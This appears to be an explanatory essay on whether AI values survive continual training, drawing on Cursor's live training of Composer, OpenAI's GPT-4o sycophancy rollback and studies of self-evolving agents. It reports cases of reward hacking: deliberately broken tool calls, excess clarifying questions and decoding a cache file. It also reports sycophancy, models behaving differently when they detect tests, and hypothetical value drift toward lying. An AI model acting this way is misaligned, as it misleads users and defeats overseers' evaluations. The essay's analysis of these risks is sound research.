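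Despite the importance of supervised fine-tuning, Google DeepMind reports in a later post that filtering bad examples out of its data often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove bad traits. The post examines three unwanted traits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. A trait can thus persist after developers remove the examples that visibly display it, which makes it harder to predict which later data might alter a model's character.

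### Displacing a trained character

Some developers also use character training, which teaches a model to show chosen traits, such as candour or curiosity, across many situations. This comes closer to instilling values than teaching refusals does. Whether these traits would survive later training depends on how much that training affects behaviour outside its subject.

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that language models often don't keep their values when they are trained further. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Betley and others in which a model trained on a narrow form of misconduct, in the best-known case writing insecure code, began to behave badly in general. As the title indicates, it is harder to produce a model that misbehaves only in the narrow area. Training can therefore change a model's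 character even when no example mentions it. These experiments used deliberately bad examples, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary updates.

Other experiments have found that models sometimes behave in ways that resist changes to their values.

### Alignment over several updates

A system that keeps learning after release would go through many updates. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on six sets of preferences, one after another, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and following instructions. Their method combines replay with two other safeguards.

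The first of these concentrates training on pairs of answers that the model still gets wrong. If σ is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer being better, the method multiplies the usual loss by (1 − σ)². This factor is 0.01 for a pair with σ = 0.9 and 0.64 for one with σ = 0.2, so pairs the model already gets right have little effect on training. After each set, the other safeguard discards the weakest parts of the change that training has made to the model's weights, treating them as noise. It then halves any part of the change that lies along the same directions as earlier updates. Li and colleagues present this as an imitation of memory consolidation in the brain.

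Another language model did part of the scoring. The final score is the average over all six sets after the last update, and the change column shows how far scores on earlier sets rose or fell as the updates continued.

| Method | Final score | Change on earlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay alone | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| Separate learned prompts | 34.0 | +3.3 |
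| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six sets trained together | 57.0 | – |

The method with separate learned prompts forgot nothing but learned little, so a model can score well on stability by failing to change. LifeAlign matched a model that had trained on all six sets at once. When Li and colleagues removed the consolidation step, the model forgot more than when they removed the adjusted loss, so most of the protection seems to have come from consolidation. Their other scores measured how closely answers matched reference texts word for word, so they are weak evidence about values. LifeAlign still forgot little when they trained it on the six sets in other orders.

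Agents that learn from their own activity raise a harder problem, because no developer selects each example they learn from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined gradually over successive steps in every model that trained on data it had generated itself. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents became less safe over as many as 800 steps even though their experience was harmless. The main cause was experience of carrying out tasks, which seems to have taught them to act without hesitation. Experience of refusing helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

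*SEABench* (2026) tests agents that rewrite their own memory, controller files and reusable skills while their weights stay frozen. It follows them over long sequences of tasks to try to determine which safety failures those rewrites cause.

### Refusals are not values

An attack success rate measures only how a model responds to harmful requests. A model could refuse them all and still flatter users or hide its mistakes. It could also refuse because it has learned to avoid certain words, as the refusals of harmless requests suggest. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, which in people would be called attitudes. Bach and colleagues also tested truthfulness, but they used questions about popular misconceptions, and answering these correctly takes knowledge as well as honesty.

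Panel studies of people instead measure whether they keep the same order of priorities. A comparable experiment would give a model many situations in which two values conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and infer its ranking of the values from its choices. After each update, the researchers would repeat the test with new situations and correlate the rankings from before and after the update, as Vecchione and colleagues did for individual people. They would also need to repeat the test on the unchanged model, because a model's answers vary between attempts, much as people's questionnaire answers do.

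Most of the models in these experiments had 2 to 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that larger models may revert faster. The Gemini results concern where safety comes from, not whether it survives further updates. A remedy that works in a small model may therefore not work in a large one.

A bigger gap is that these experiments tested few updates. Alssum and colleagues tested one update after safety training, Bach and colleagues four and Li and colleagues six. Bach and colleagues also measured how far they could shift a model's weights at random before its refusals collapsed. After one round of fine-tuning on the examples near the median, the models kept 83 and 88 per cent of that margin. If every later update removed the same share of what remained, ten updates would leave between 16 and 27 per cent. But the losses might shrink with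 each update, as they did when Ji and colleagues' models approached a floor, or grow if the remaining safeguards depended on one another. Distinguishing these possibilities would take an experiment with dozens of updates and the same test after each.

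## Deployed AI systems with frozen and with updated weights

At least one company, Cursor, retrains an AI model on its users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026 by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes the method. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and Composer is its model for writing and changing code. Releasing a version every five hours would produce about 34 a week, while the longest laboratory sequence of safety updates described above had six.

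### What most products do

Composer is an exception. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, contrasts Cursor's practice with that of most other providers, which train on fixed datasets or pay people to judge answers, then release a new model every few months. Those providers keep the weights frozen between releases because of the cost and forgetting described earlier.

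Many products and research agents therefore add external memory to a frozen model. ChatGPT keeps a memory of individual users. Some agents rewrite their own instructions, notes and stored skills as they work.

Developers can also save what people do with one model and use it to train the next, so the models learn from use, but only once per release. Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of recorded work in Cursor's editor.

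### How Cursor retrains Composer

In each cycle, Cursor's editor records how people respond to the deployed model's work. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, numbers that rate how well the model did. A training program then adjusts the weights so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Cursor runs the adjusted model through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The next cycle uses people's responses to the new version.

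The speed matters because the feedback should be about the model being trained. If people were reacting to last month's version, training might push a behaviour well past the point where it helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

Training on feedback from users cannot build a model from nothing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explained that people will not use a bad model, so they would never supply the feedback to improve it. Cursor first trains Composer on simulated coding tasks and releases it to users only when it is already good.

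Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Cursor did not publish the starting levels or the number of users, or state whether the changes are relative. If they are relative, and 80 of every 100 edits had stayed in the code before, about 82 would have stayed afterwards. The gains are modest, and the only source for them is the company that sells the product.

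These are also gains in usefulness. Users may send fewer dissatisfied messages because the code is better or because the model describes its work more flatteringly. CursorBench measures coding, so it might not detect that a model had become less honest about its mistakes. Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well, or how much effort a model puts into a task.

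### Two exploits

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Composer did this at least twice during live training.

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending correctly formed requests, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded every training example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for one and began to send broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and the model fails four times out of five on some type of task. An honest attempt then gets −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts rarer. Broken calls lead to no correction, so they become more common as honest attempts decline. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

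In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Asking is often right, but the reward did not penalize asking too many questions, so the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

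The company had used the same incentive on purpose in Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next change. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts,

average reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below a quarter. Tab, which Cursor updated every 1.5 to 2 hours, ended up making 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer. Holding back was a virtue in Tab and a fault in Composer, although the arithmetic behind it was similar.

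The episode with the questions resembles a change in values more than the one with the broken calls does. Composer's balance between caution and getting the work done shifted without anyone choosing it. Cursor could correct the shift because it was counting edits. If Composer had instead become less willing to admit uncertainty, Cursor would have needed to measure that to notice.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to sustain in live training than in simulation, because users trying to finish their work complain. In one simulated exploit, Composer 2.5 was training on invented tasks when it decoded a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's name and inputs. But user complaints protect against exploits only if the reward captures what users really want, and only when users can see the fault.

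### Whether the loop still runs

The latest direct evidence that Cursor was training Composer on live use is a statement Cassano made a couple of weeks after Composer 2 launched in March 2026. He said the company was shipping a new version "continuously every few hours". He expected the interval between versions to lengthen, because agents were taking on longer tasks and users would take longer to react.

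Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 in May describes simulated environments and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, but does not mention live training. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor took the name Grok Build in November. Neither source explains how the models are now trained, so live training may have continued, stopped or moved to another model.

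### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed AI system's character can change even if its weights are frozen between updates, because developers replace the weights. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, it released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" at the start and end of that year would have compared different sets of weights under one name.

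An update to ChatGPT that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

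A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in the weighting could do this. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 40 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, with 0.74 against 0.72. If it counts for 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, with 0.75 against 0.70. The scores on each measure stay the same and only their weighting changes, much as the patients with ventromedial damage seemed to keep their moral principles but resolve conflicts between them differently.

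OpenAI's tests on prepared questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

This makes Cursor's A/B results less reassuring. Both companies judged a model partly by how satisfied its users were, and users can be satisfied with a reply that misleads them. Cursor's count of edits that stay in the code is harder to raise by flattery, but bad code can also stay if nobody notices the fault. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

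By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the updated model was sycophantic, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI still had the old weights. No comparable procedure exists for a person whose character has changed. But restoring the weights does not erase past conversations, and a system with external memory could keep notes that the withdrawn version had written. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over personality problems as well as safety problems.

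### Conduct that changes while the weights do not

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair also shows how much a model's behavior can change without any training. OpenAI edited the system prompt and left the weights unchanged, and it says the edit reduced much of the harm. It had also seen users' stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

A conversation can have a similar influence, because a language model's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to. A gradual departure from a model's trained character over a long conversation is called persona drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's candour starts at its trained level of 1 and that a user keeps pressing for agreement:

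candour of next reply = 0.3 × trained level + 0.7 × candour of last reply − 0.1

The first three replies score 0.9, 0.83 and 0.78 for candour, and the score settles at about 0.67. If the trained level counted for only 0.1 and the last reply for 0.9, candour would fall by 10% with every reply, to 0.12 after twenty. The model's weights would not have changed, and a new conversation would start at 1 again. If the model had saved a note during the conversation that this user dislikes criticism, the next one might start lower.

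A model can also lose an instruction during a long task. Composer can take in about 200,000 tokens at once, but Cassano said that in training it works on tasks of millions of tokens by summarising its progress and starting again from the summary. If a programmer says at the start that nobody may touch the payment system and the summary leaves this out, the model will continue as if it had never received the instruction.

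In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn entirely through such stored text. All used the same frozen model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. They worked through four sequences of tasks, which involved querying databases, calling software tools for users or carrying out simulated science experiments. The only feedback after each task was whether the agent had succeeded. After every 50 tasks, the researchers tested the agent on separate examples of every task type, including types it had not yet met or had already finished.

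They compared three methods. ReasoningBank stores notes on past tasks and fetches the single note most similar to the current request. GEPA rewrites a section of the instructions that the agent reads before every task. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, notes, skills and the program that controls the agent. The table gives averages over the four sequences, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Gain on tasks just practised | Loss on other tasks | Net gain at the end |
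|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The stability–plasticity dilemma therefore appears even when no weights change. GEPA both learned and lost the most, because every rule it wrote applied to every later task. After practice on databases, its instructions told the agent to explore first, which made it worse at requests where it should have asked the user for missing details. GEPA also shortened old rules when it added new ones. In one sequence it cut 3,386 characters of advice about databases to 1,034, and the gain on one database disappeared.

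One result concerns a disposition as well as a skill: whether agents ask for information they need when users leave it out. At first the agents asked in only about 4 to 6 per cent of such cases and otherwise guessed. Practice with GEPA raised the figure to 29.8 per cent. The agents then practised similar tasks in which users supplied everything and questions counted against them. When tested again on incomplete requests, GEPA's agent asked in only 11.2 per cent of cases. With Meta-Harness, in a longer sequence, the rate fell from 60.8 to 8.5 per cent after a single edit replaced the rule against guessing with an instruction to act at once.

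Composer had drifted towards asking too many questions as its weights changed, while a few lines of text led these agents to ask less often. Neither had learned to ask when information was missing and act when it was not. ReasoningBank stored advice to ask and advice to act, but complete and incomplete requests looked so alike that, by the end, it retrieved a note from the wrong kind of task for 52 per cent of the incomplete ones.

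Checking edits before accepting them helped preserve the agent's performance on other tasks, though partly by keeping the agent from changing much. Meta-Harness kept an edit only if accuracy improved on the current tasks. In two of the sequences, this check rejected at least half of the proposed edits, and the agent lost almost nothing on its other tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, the losses rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points in one sequence and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the other.

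### What observing these systems can show

An A/B test can show that an update changed how users reacted, because the comparison group uses the older version during the same weeks. The GPT-4o episode shows that a model's character can change within one release and that a company can undo the change. Chen and colleagues could trace a change in conduct to particular sentences in an agent's instructions, which is impossible with a person and very hard with weights. But Chen and colleagues measured task success, and neither Cursor nor OpenAI reports repeated measurements of a model's priorities over months of updates, so none of their accounts contains a figure comparable to the twelve-year correlation for Dutch adults.

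Small losses are especially dangerous when updates are frequent. Suppose each update lowers a model's honesty score by 0.1 points out of 100, and the developer blocks a release only if the score falls more than one point below the previous version's. Every release would pass, but at one update every five hours, the model would lose about 14 points over 144 updates in 30 days. Comparing each version with a fixed early one would catch the decline within eleven updates, provided the test was precise enough.

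A model's user base can change too. If a model becomes blunter, people who dislike bluntness may leave, and feedback from those who remain will favour bluntness. The model would partly create the surroundings that keep its character stable, as adults do when they choose friends who suit them. Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which could lead one product to develop several characters.

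Before each release, a developer with a training loop like Cursor's could run the value-ranking test proposed above for laboratory models, comparing the new version with a frozen early copy. The test would also need cases disguised as ordinary work, since Cassano reports that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

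## Arguments over which design would reproduce human stability

A developer who wants an AI system's values to last as long as an adult's can stop its learning at release, or let it keep learning and try to protect the values. Most of the debate concerns systems that do not exist yet. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, no company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and that Cursor's retraining covers only coding. The arguments therefore depend on small experiments, a few products and comparisons with people.

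### The case for frozen weights

If a model's weights are frozen, people use the same model that testers examined. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware in tests before its release. That result remains informative until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay frozen, but if CodeBot learns from its users, after some months the tested model is no longer the one people use.

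CodeBot could lose its caution without any attack. When it refuses a request, some users protest that they are security professionals testing their own systems, and most of them are telling the truth. A model trained on user satisfaction will learn that giving in after a protest usually goes well. But a criminal who receives working malware is satisfied too. If 95 of every 100 people who protest have a good reason and five do not, all 100 may rate the answer highly, and the five harmful cases will look the same as the rest in the ratings.

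Freezing also rules out the kind of loss that harmless maths training caused in Llama 2's refusals.

More frequent testing would help, but in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) considers current evaluations and post-training too expensive to repeat continually. In one of her hypothetical cases, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. A learning model might also adapt to the tests, improving its scores without improving its conduct elsewhere.

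Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, adds that letting models learn during use would give control over them to people with less expertise. In his example, a developer takes care that its model does not discriminate by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then gradually teaches it to discriminate through daily use, without meaning to. The agent is less able than the developer to notice the problem. When weights are frozen, the people who shape a model are mostly the ones best equipped to test it.

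### What freezing leaves open

Freezing a model's weights does not necessarily keep its behavior the same. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that memory settings, system instructions, objectives and access to information can all change what a fixed model does across sessions. It recommends testing whole histories of use, for example to see whether a system treats a doubtful interpretation as more certain each time it comes up. Simulated users can help find such patterns, but only evidence from real people can show whether the patterns harm them.

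The Oxford initiative considers memory the smaller danger, because a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a good reason to prefer stored notes to weight updates. But a year of notes may still make pre-release test results out of date, since a few lines of new instructions stopped some agents from asking for missing information.

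Freezing a model's weights can cause it to violate a value when the world changes. Chan gives the example of self-driving cars, which should respect traffic laws by day and by night, and should still do so after the laws change. A car with frozen weights and no source of new information would keep following the old rules and so break the law. Keeping the value requires learning new facts, though external memory could supply many of them.

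A fully frozen system is also a poor model of human stability, because it avoids the stability–plasticity dilemma by giving up plasticity, whereas adults keep their values while they learn. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche (2026) compares frozen models with external memory to amnesic patients who rely on diaries, though he notes that such patients can still learn skills, as H.M. did.

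A developer who only wants a system's values to last has no reason to care whether the method resembles a brain. But freezing is not enough for a developer who wants the system to keep learning for years, as a colleague does.

### The case for training that continues

Continual training is closer to what happens in people, whose synapses change every day. Engineers already have rough versions of replay and of learning at several speeds. In small models, replaying a few hundred safety examples preserved refusals well.

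Supporters also argue that a system that stops learning gets worse. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, say a system should never stop learning when its environment is too complex for it to master and it still receives a reward signal showing how well it is doing. A program that has completely solved checkers can stop, because it has nothing left to learn. Most deployed systems face four kinds of change. Their own actions alter their surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. Outside conditions shift with the seasons or the market. People revise the goals, for instance when regulators issue new rules. And situations arise that are unlike any in their training.

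One example is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced an algorithm that kept learning how to match drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and Lyft's annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before the full launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new systems in live use to check that the new one was safe and worked better.

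Behdin and colleagues reject the claim that fixed systems are safer. They argue that a fixed system either deteriorates as the world changes or depends on people to retrain it, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback system that can take over if the learning system misbehaves.

The argument is more persuasive for skills than for values. Behdin and colleagues limit it to systems with a trustworthy reward signal. Lyft, for example, can count completed rides, but nobody has a comparable measure of honesty. When OpenAI gave users' approval more influence on GPT-4o, the model became overly flattering.

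Continual training could also let developers correct faults quickly. Subramani and Arike list this among the benefits in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third part of a series of posts that deals mostly with risks, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026). If an agent handled a new situation badly, its developer could retrain it at once, which might work more reliably than adding a line to its instructions. Subramani and Arike caution that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values equally well.

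A more ambitious claim is that some learning is impossible without changing the weights. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible brain-like AI, argues for this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans, starting with Stone Age brains, invented science and industry without an outside teacher, but Byrnes thinks today's language models could not. He argues that notes alone would not be enough because these models cope badly with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their weights. One commenter doubted this, suggesting that clever adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes.

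Byrnes's argument does not favour continual training as a way to preserve values, however. Some procedure inside the box has to decide which new ideas the models keep. He argues that only a procedure that selects whatever gets results could work for long, and that the influence of the human text the models started from, including any decency they had picked up from it, would fade century by century. If he is right, the design with the most room to learn is also the least likely to keep its original values.

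*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) supports part of the case for changing weights. It compared eight ways of updating a Qwen model with 8 billion weights as the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain vanished after the biology stage. Only one method ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the weights while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

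That stable method did poorly in another test, which required the model to update its beliefs after some facts on Wikipedia had changed. Trial-and-error learning from rewards did better, but noisy rewards easily misled it. The methods that were good at preserving what the model knew were therefore slow to correct its mistakes. A method that reliably preserves a model's values could also preserve flaws in its character.

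### Training by the job instead of the developer

Subramani and Arike describe several ways a model that learns after release could lose its values. One is that its developer would no longer choose its training material. During post-training, a company can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, the model learns from its job and shifts toward whatever behavior scores well there. They note that people paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and that people in sales often get better at manipulating others.

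The comparison with work has limits. The English police trainees showed no detectable change in values, and a saleswoman who exaggerates at work still has a family, friends and a conscience formed elsewhere. An AI sales agent that learns only from sales has nothing outside that work to keep its values steady, so the same incentives could change it more.

### Values reorganised by reflection

A model might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, whom Subramani and Arike quote, calls one such process value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of "other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". His main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which explains many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they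 conflict.

The result can be admirable, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, or terrible, as when someone concludes that killing everyone is the way to end suffering. It can also be hard to detect. Suppose an AI shop assistant values honesty, patience and fair prices, and comes to see all three as ways of keeping customers happy. It will pass the old tests because it will behave as before wherever honesty pleases people, but it will lie when a customer would be happier not knowing the truth.

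Subramani and Arike expect several things to prompt such reflection. Goals such as honesty and helpfulness can conflict, and an agent must then decide which comes first. Human preferences may be unclear in a new situation. Developers may encourage reflection, and Anthropic hopes its Claude models will examine their values and come to hold them as their own. An agent's picture of the world can also change. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's future self and not at all about others.

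An agent's conclusions used to disappear when a conversation ended. If it can save them to memory or its weights, they can guide its later conduct. But the agent might reflect only on how to reach its goals, without questioning the goals themselves. Subramani and Arike acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about this. They also think sufficiently thorough character training might instill values that reflection would not overturn.

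Adults also reflect on their values and reach lasting conclusions, but most do not reorganise their values around a single principle. Feelings may be one reason, since patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more willing than healthy people to follow the simple rule of saving more lives. If feelings normally limit how far people follow a simple principle, a model would need something else to do this.

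### Values that spread between copies

Copies of an AI agent may share a memory store or the same weight updates, so one copy's conclusions could reach all of them at once, whereas a person who becomes cynical has to persuade others one at a time. Alex Mallen, whom Subramani and Arike cite, argues that a desire for lasting influence is especially likely to spread this way, because it gives a copy a motive to shape the others.

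In the cases known so far, chatbot personas have spread through people. Some users have posted prompts that recreate a persona that had encouraged them to share it. These cases are weak evidence about what would happen if agents shared memory directly. Only a few agents do so now, such as coding agents that work on one project and read the same instruction file.

### Losing the last word

Safety training now comes near the end of a model's development, so little training follows that could undo it. With continual training, the model would keep learning from its daily work afterward, which Subramani and Arike call the loss of the last-mover advantage. Continual training would also make tests before release less informative, because an agent's behavior might depend on months of accumulated memories. Testers can invent thousands of scenarios, but they would find it much harder to invent a believable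 history in which each memory follows from earlier ones.

Letting an agent keep learning during use would also weaken the practice of leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. The agent could learn the missing material later, and a malicious user could supply it piece by piece. A company that offers fine-tuning can screen a customer's whole dataset at once, but single pieces would be harder to recognise as dangerous.

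People seem to keep their values without having to learn them last. Children learn much of what they care about before they learn a trade, and decades of work usually leave most of it in place. Language models learn to refuse requests at the end of their initial training, and later training can easily weaken those refusals. Human values may last longer because they are involved in almost everything a person learns afterwards, or because the feelings that helped form them stay active throughout life.

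### Designs in between

Several designs would let a model learn while limiting how it can change. Subramani and Arike favour *readable external memory*, in which the agent stores its lessons as ordinary text that people can inspect, edit or delete. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth part of their series, describes a method by Biddulph and Carroll in which a second model examines which answers earned high rewards and writes better instructions for the first. The lessons stay visible, but the method performs worse than training the weights, and a single set of instructions may be too short to hold every useful strategy. An agent whose whole character is stored as text could also copy it into other agents without access to any weights.

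Under *bounded updates*, the model may learn only while it stays within some measured distance of the tested version. The Oxford initiative suggests testing it again automatically whenever it exceeds that distance. But the bound limits useful learning too, and Subramani and Arike think the hardest research may need unbounded updates. Choosing what to measure is also difficult. The shop program lost its candour when one weight moved by 0.5, but kept it when both weights moved by 0.5, a total distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. A limit of 0.6 would therefore allow the harmful change and forbid the harmless one.

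Measuring answers instead of weights would avoid this mistake, but only for the questions asked. Knoche points out that learning can change what a model counts as deception or harm. The model might then apply the same rule to fewer cases. If developers checked the internal features that produce refusals every time they updated the model, they might find damage before its conduct changed, but the Oxford initiative acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet.

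A company could instead keep a continually learning model in-house and release *tested snapshots* with frozen weights. Users would have to wait for improvements, and each release would need a full round of tests. The company's own staff would still work with the untested version, so the risk would move inside the company. Subramani and Arike think this arrangement is plausible, but they expect open-source developers to release models with unbounded updates, which could pressure companies to do the same.

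Testers could also let copies of a system learn for a while under controlled conditions and try to predict how the copies will change, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. The researchers accept that small differences in starting state might grow until two copies behave quite differently. A few good test runs would then be little help in predicting the next one.

*Regular character training* trains the model on a few examples of good conduct before each release, perhaps daily. Suppose a model's candour starts at 1, and each day's work moves it 10 per cent of the way towards the 0.5 that the job rewards. Without character training, it ends up near 0.5. If daily character training closes 5 per cent of the gap back to 1, candour settles at about 0.67, and closing 10 per cent raises it only to about 0.76. The training holds the value at a compromise, and stronger training takes more time and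 may undo some of what the job taught. It also protects only the traits that the developer thought to include. If the model's idea of honesty has shifted, examples that rely on the word "honest" may reinforce the wrong conduct.

### Human stabilisers and their counterparts

The table lists what seems to keep adults' values stable and the closest equivalents an AI developer could use. Some of the human stabilisers have much better evidence than others. For example, nobody has shown that replay preserves values over decades.

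| Human stabiliser | What it does | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Moves new learning slowly into lasting connections | Weights that update at several speeds | Slow weights keep any repeated lesson, good or bad |
| Metaplasticity | May make well-used synapses harder to change | Penalties on changing important weights | Penalties can block harmless joint changes, and rarely used values count as unimportant |
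| Replay | Reactivates old experience alongside new | Retraining on stored safety examples | The developer picks the examples, and nobody knows how the brain picks |
| Caution towards poorly fitting information | Lets people learn quickly what fits their beliefs and slowly what does not | Filtering out examples that demand large corrections | Ordinary training makes its largest corrections where the mismatch is greatest |
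| Self-selected surroundings (niche picking) | Supply experience that mostly agrees with a person's values | Choosing the model's training data and tasks | Customers and developers do the choosing, often for other reasons |
| Inborn drives and feelings | Keep rewarding similar things throughout life | A fixed reward, or regular character training | Developers can change the reward, and the model can learn to exploit it |
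| Family, friends and colleagues | Notice a change in character and object | Monitoring and user complaints | Most users see a few conversations, and flattered users rarely complain |
| Daily routine | Limits situations that call for unfamiliar choices | Narrow tasks and standing instructions | One model may meet millions of different situations a day |

The fourth row comes from Chan's comparison of AI systems with the brain. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, she describes human knowledge as a web of beliefs, with logic and fundamental values at the centre and everyday facts at the edge. Experience affects the edge first, and people often explain away a conflict instead of revising the centre. If an honest man loses his job after reporting a fraud, he may blame his employer and go on valuing honesty.

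Chan asks whether engineers could use replay or weight penalties to build a fixed module for core beliefs. The Oxford initiative likewise suggests separating the stable parts of a network from the parts that learn. Both ideas require engineers to locate a model's values or build them into a separate part from the start. Evidence from brain injuries suggests that human values are not confined to one part of the brain.

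A continually trained model could also change much faster than a person. The Dutch panel's corrected figures imply that each year people lose 2 to 4 per cent of their distance from the average on a value. If a model were updated every five hours and lost the same share of its character each time, it would lose between half and three quarters of it in a week. To match a person over a calendar year, it could lose only about 0.001 to 0.002 per cent with each of its roughly 1,750 updates. Real losses need not add up so regularly, but it clearly makes more sense to compare a model with a person by how much new experience each has absorbed than by calendar time.

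The number of copies that share an update also matters. Suppose 1,000 people each have an experience that shifts their honesty by 0.1, up or down at random. Their average honesty moves by only about 0.003. If one copy of a model has such an experience and the developer applies the full update to all 1,000 copies, every copy moves by 0.1 in the same direction. Averaging the experiences of all the copies before updating would remove most of the random error, but not a bias they all share, such as a reward for pleasing users. People in different towns and jobs face different pressures, which partly cancel out across a society.

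AI systems have an advantage over people in that a developer who has saved a model's old weights can restore them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and the model loses everything useful it learned after the saved version. If a value eroded over hundreds of updates, no single version marks where the problem began. The restored model may also drift the same way again if it returns to the same work with the same rewards.

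### Whether the human case justifies confidence

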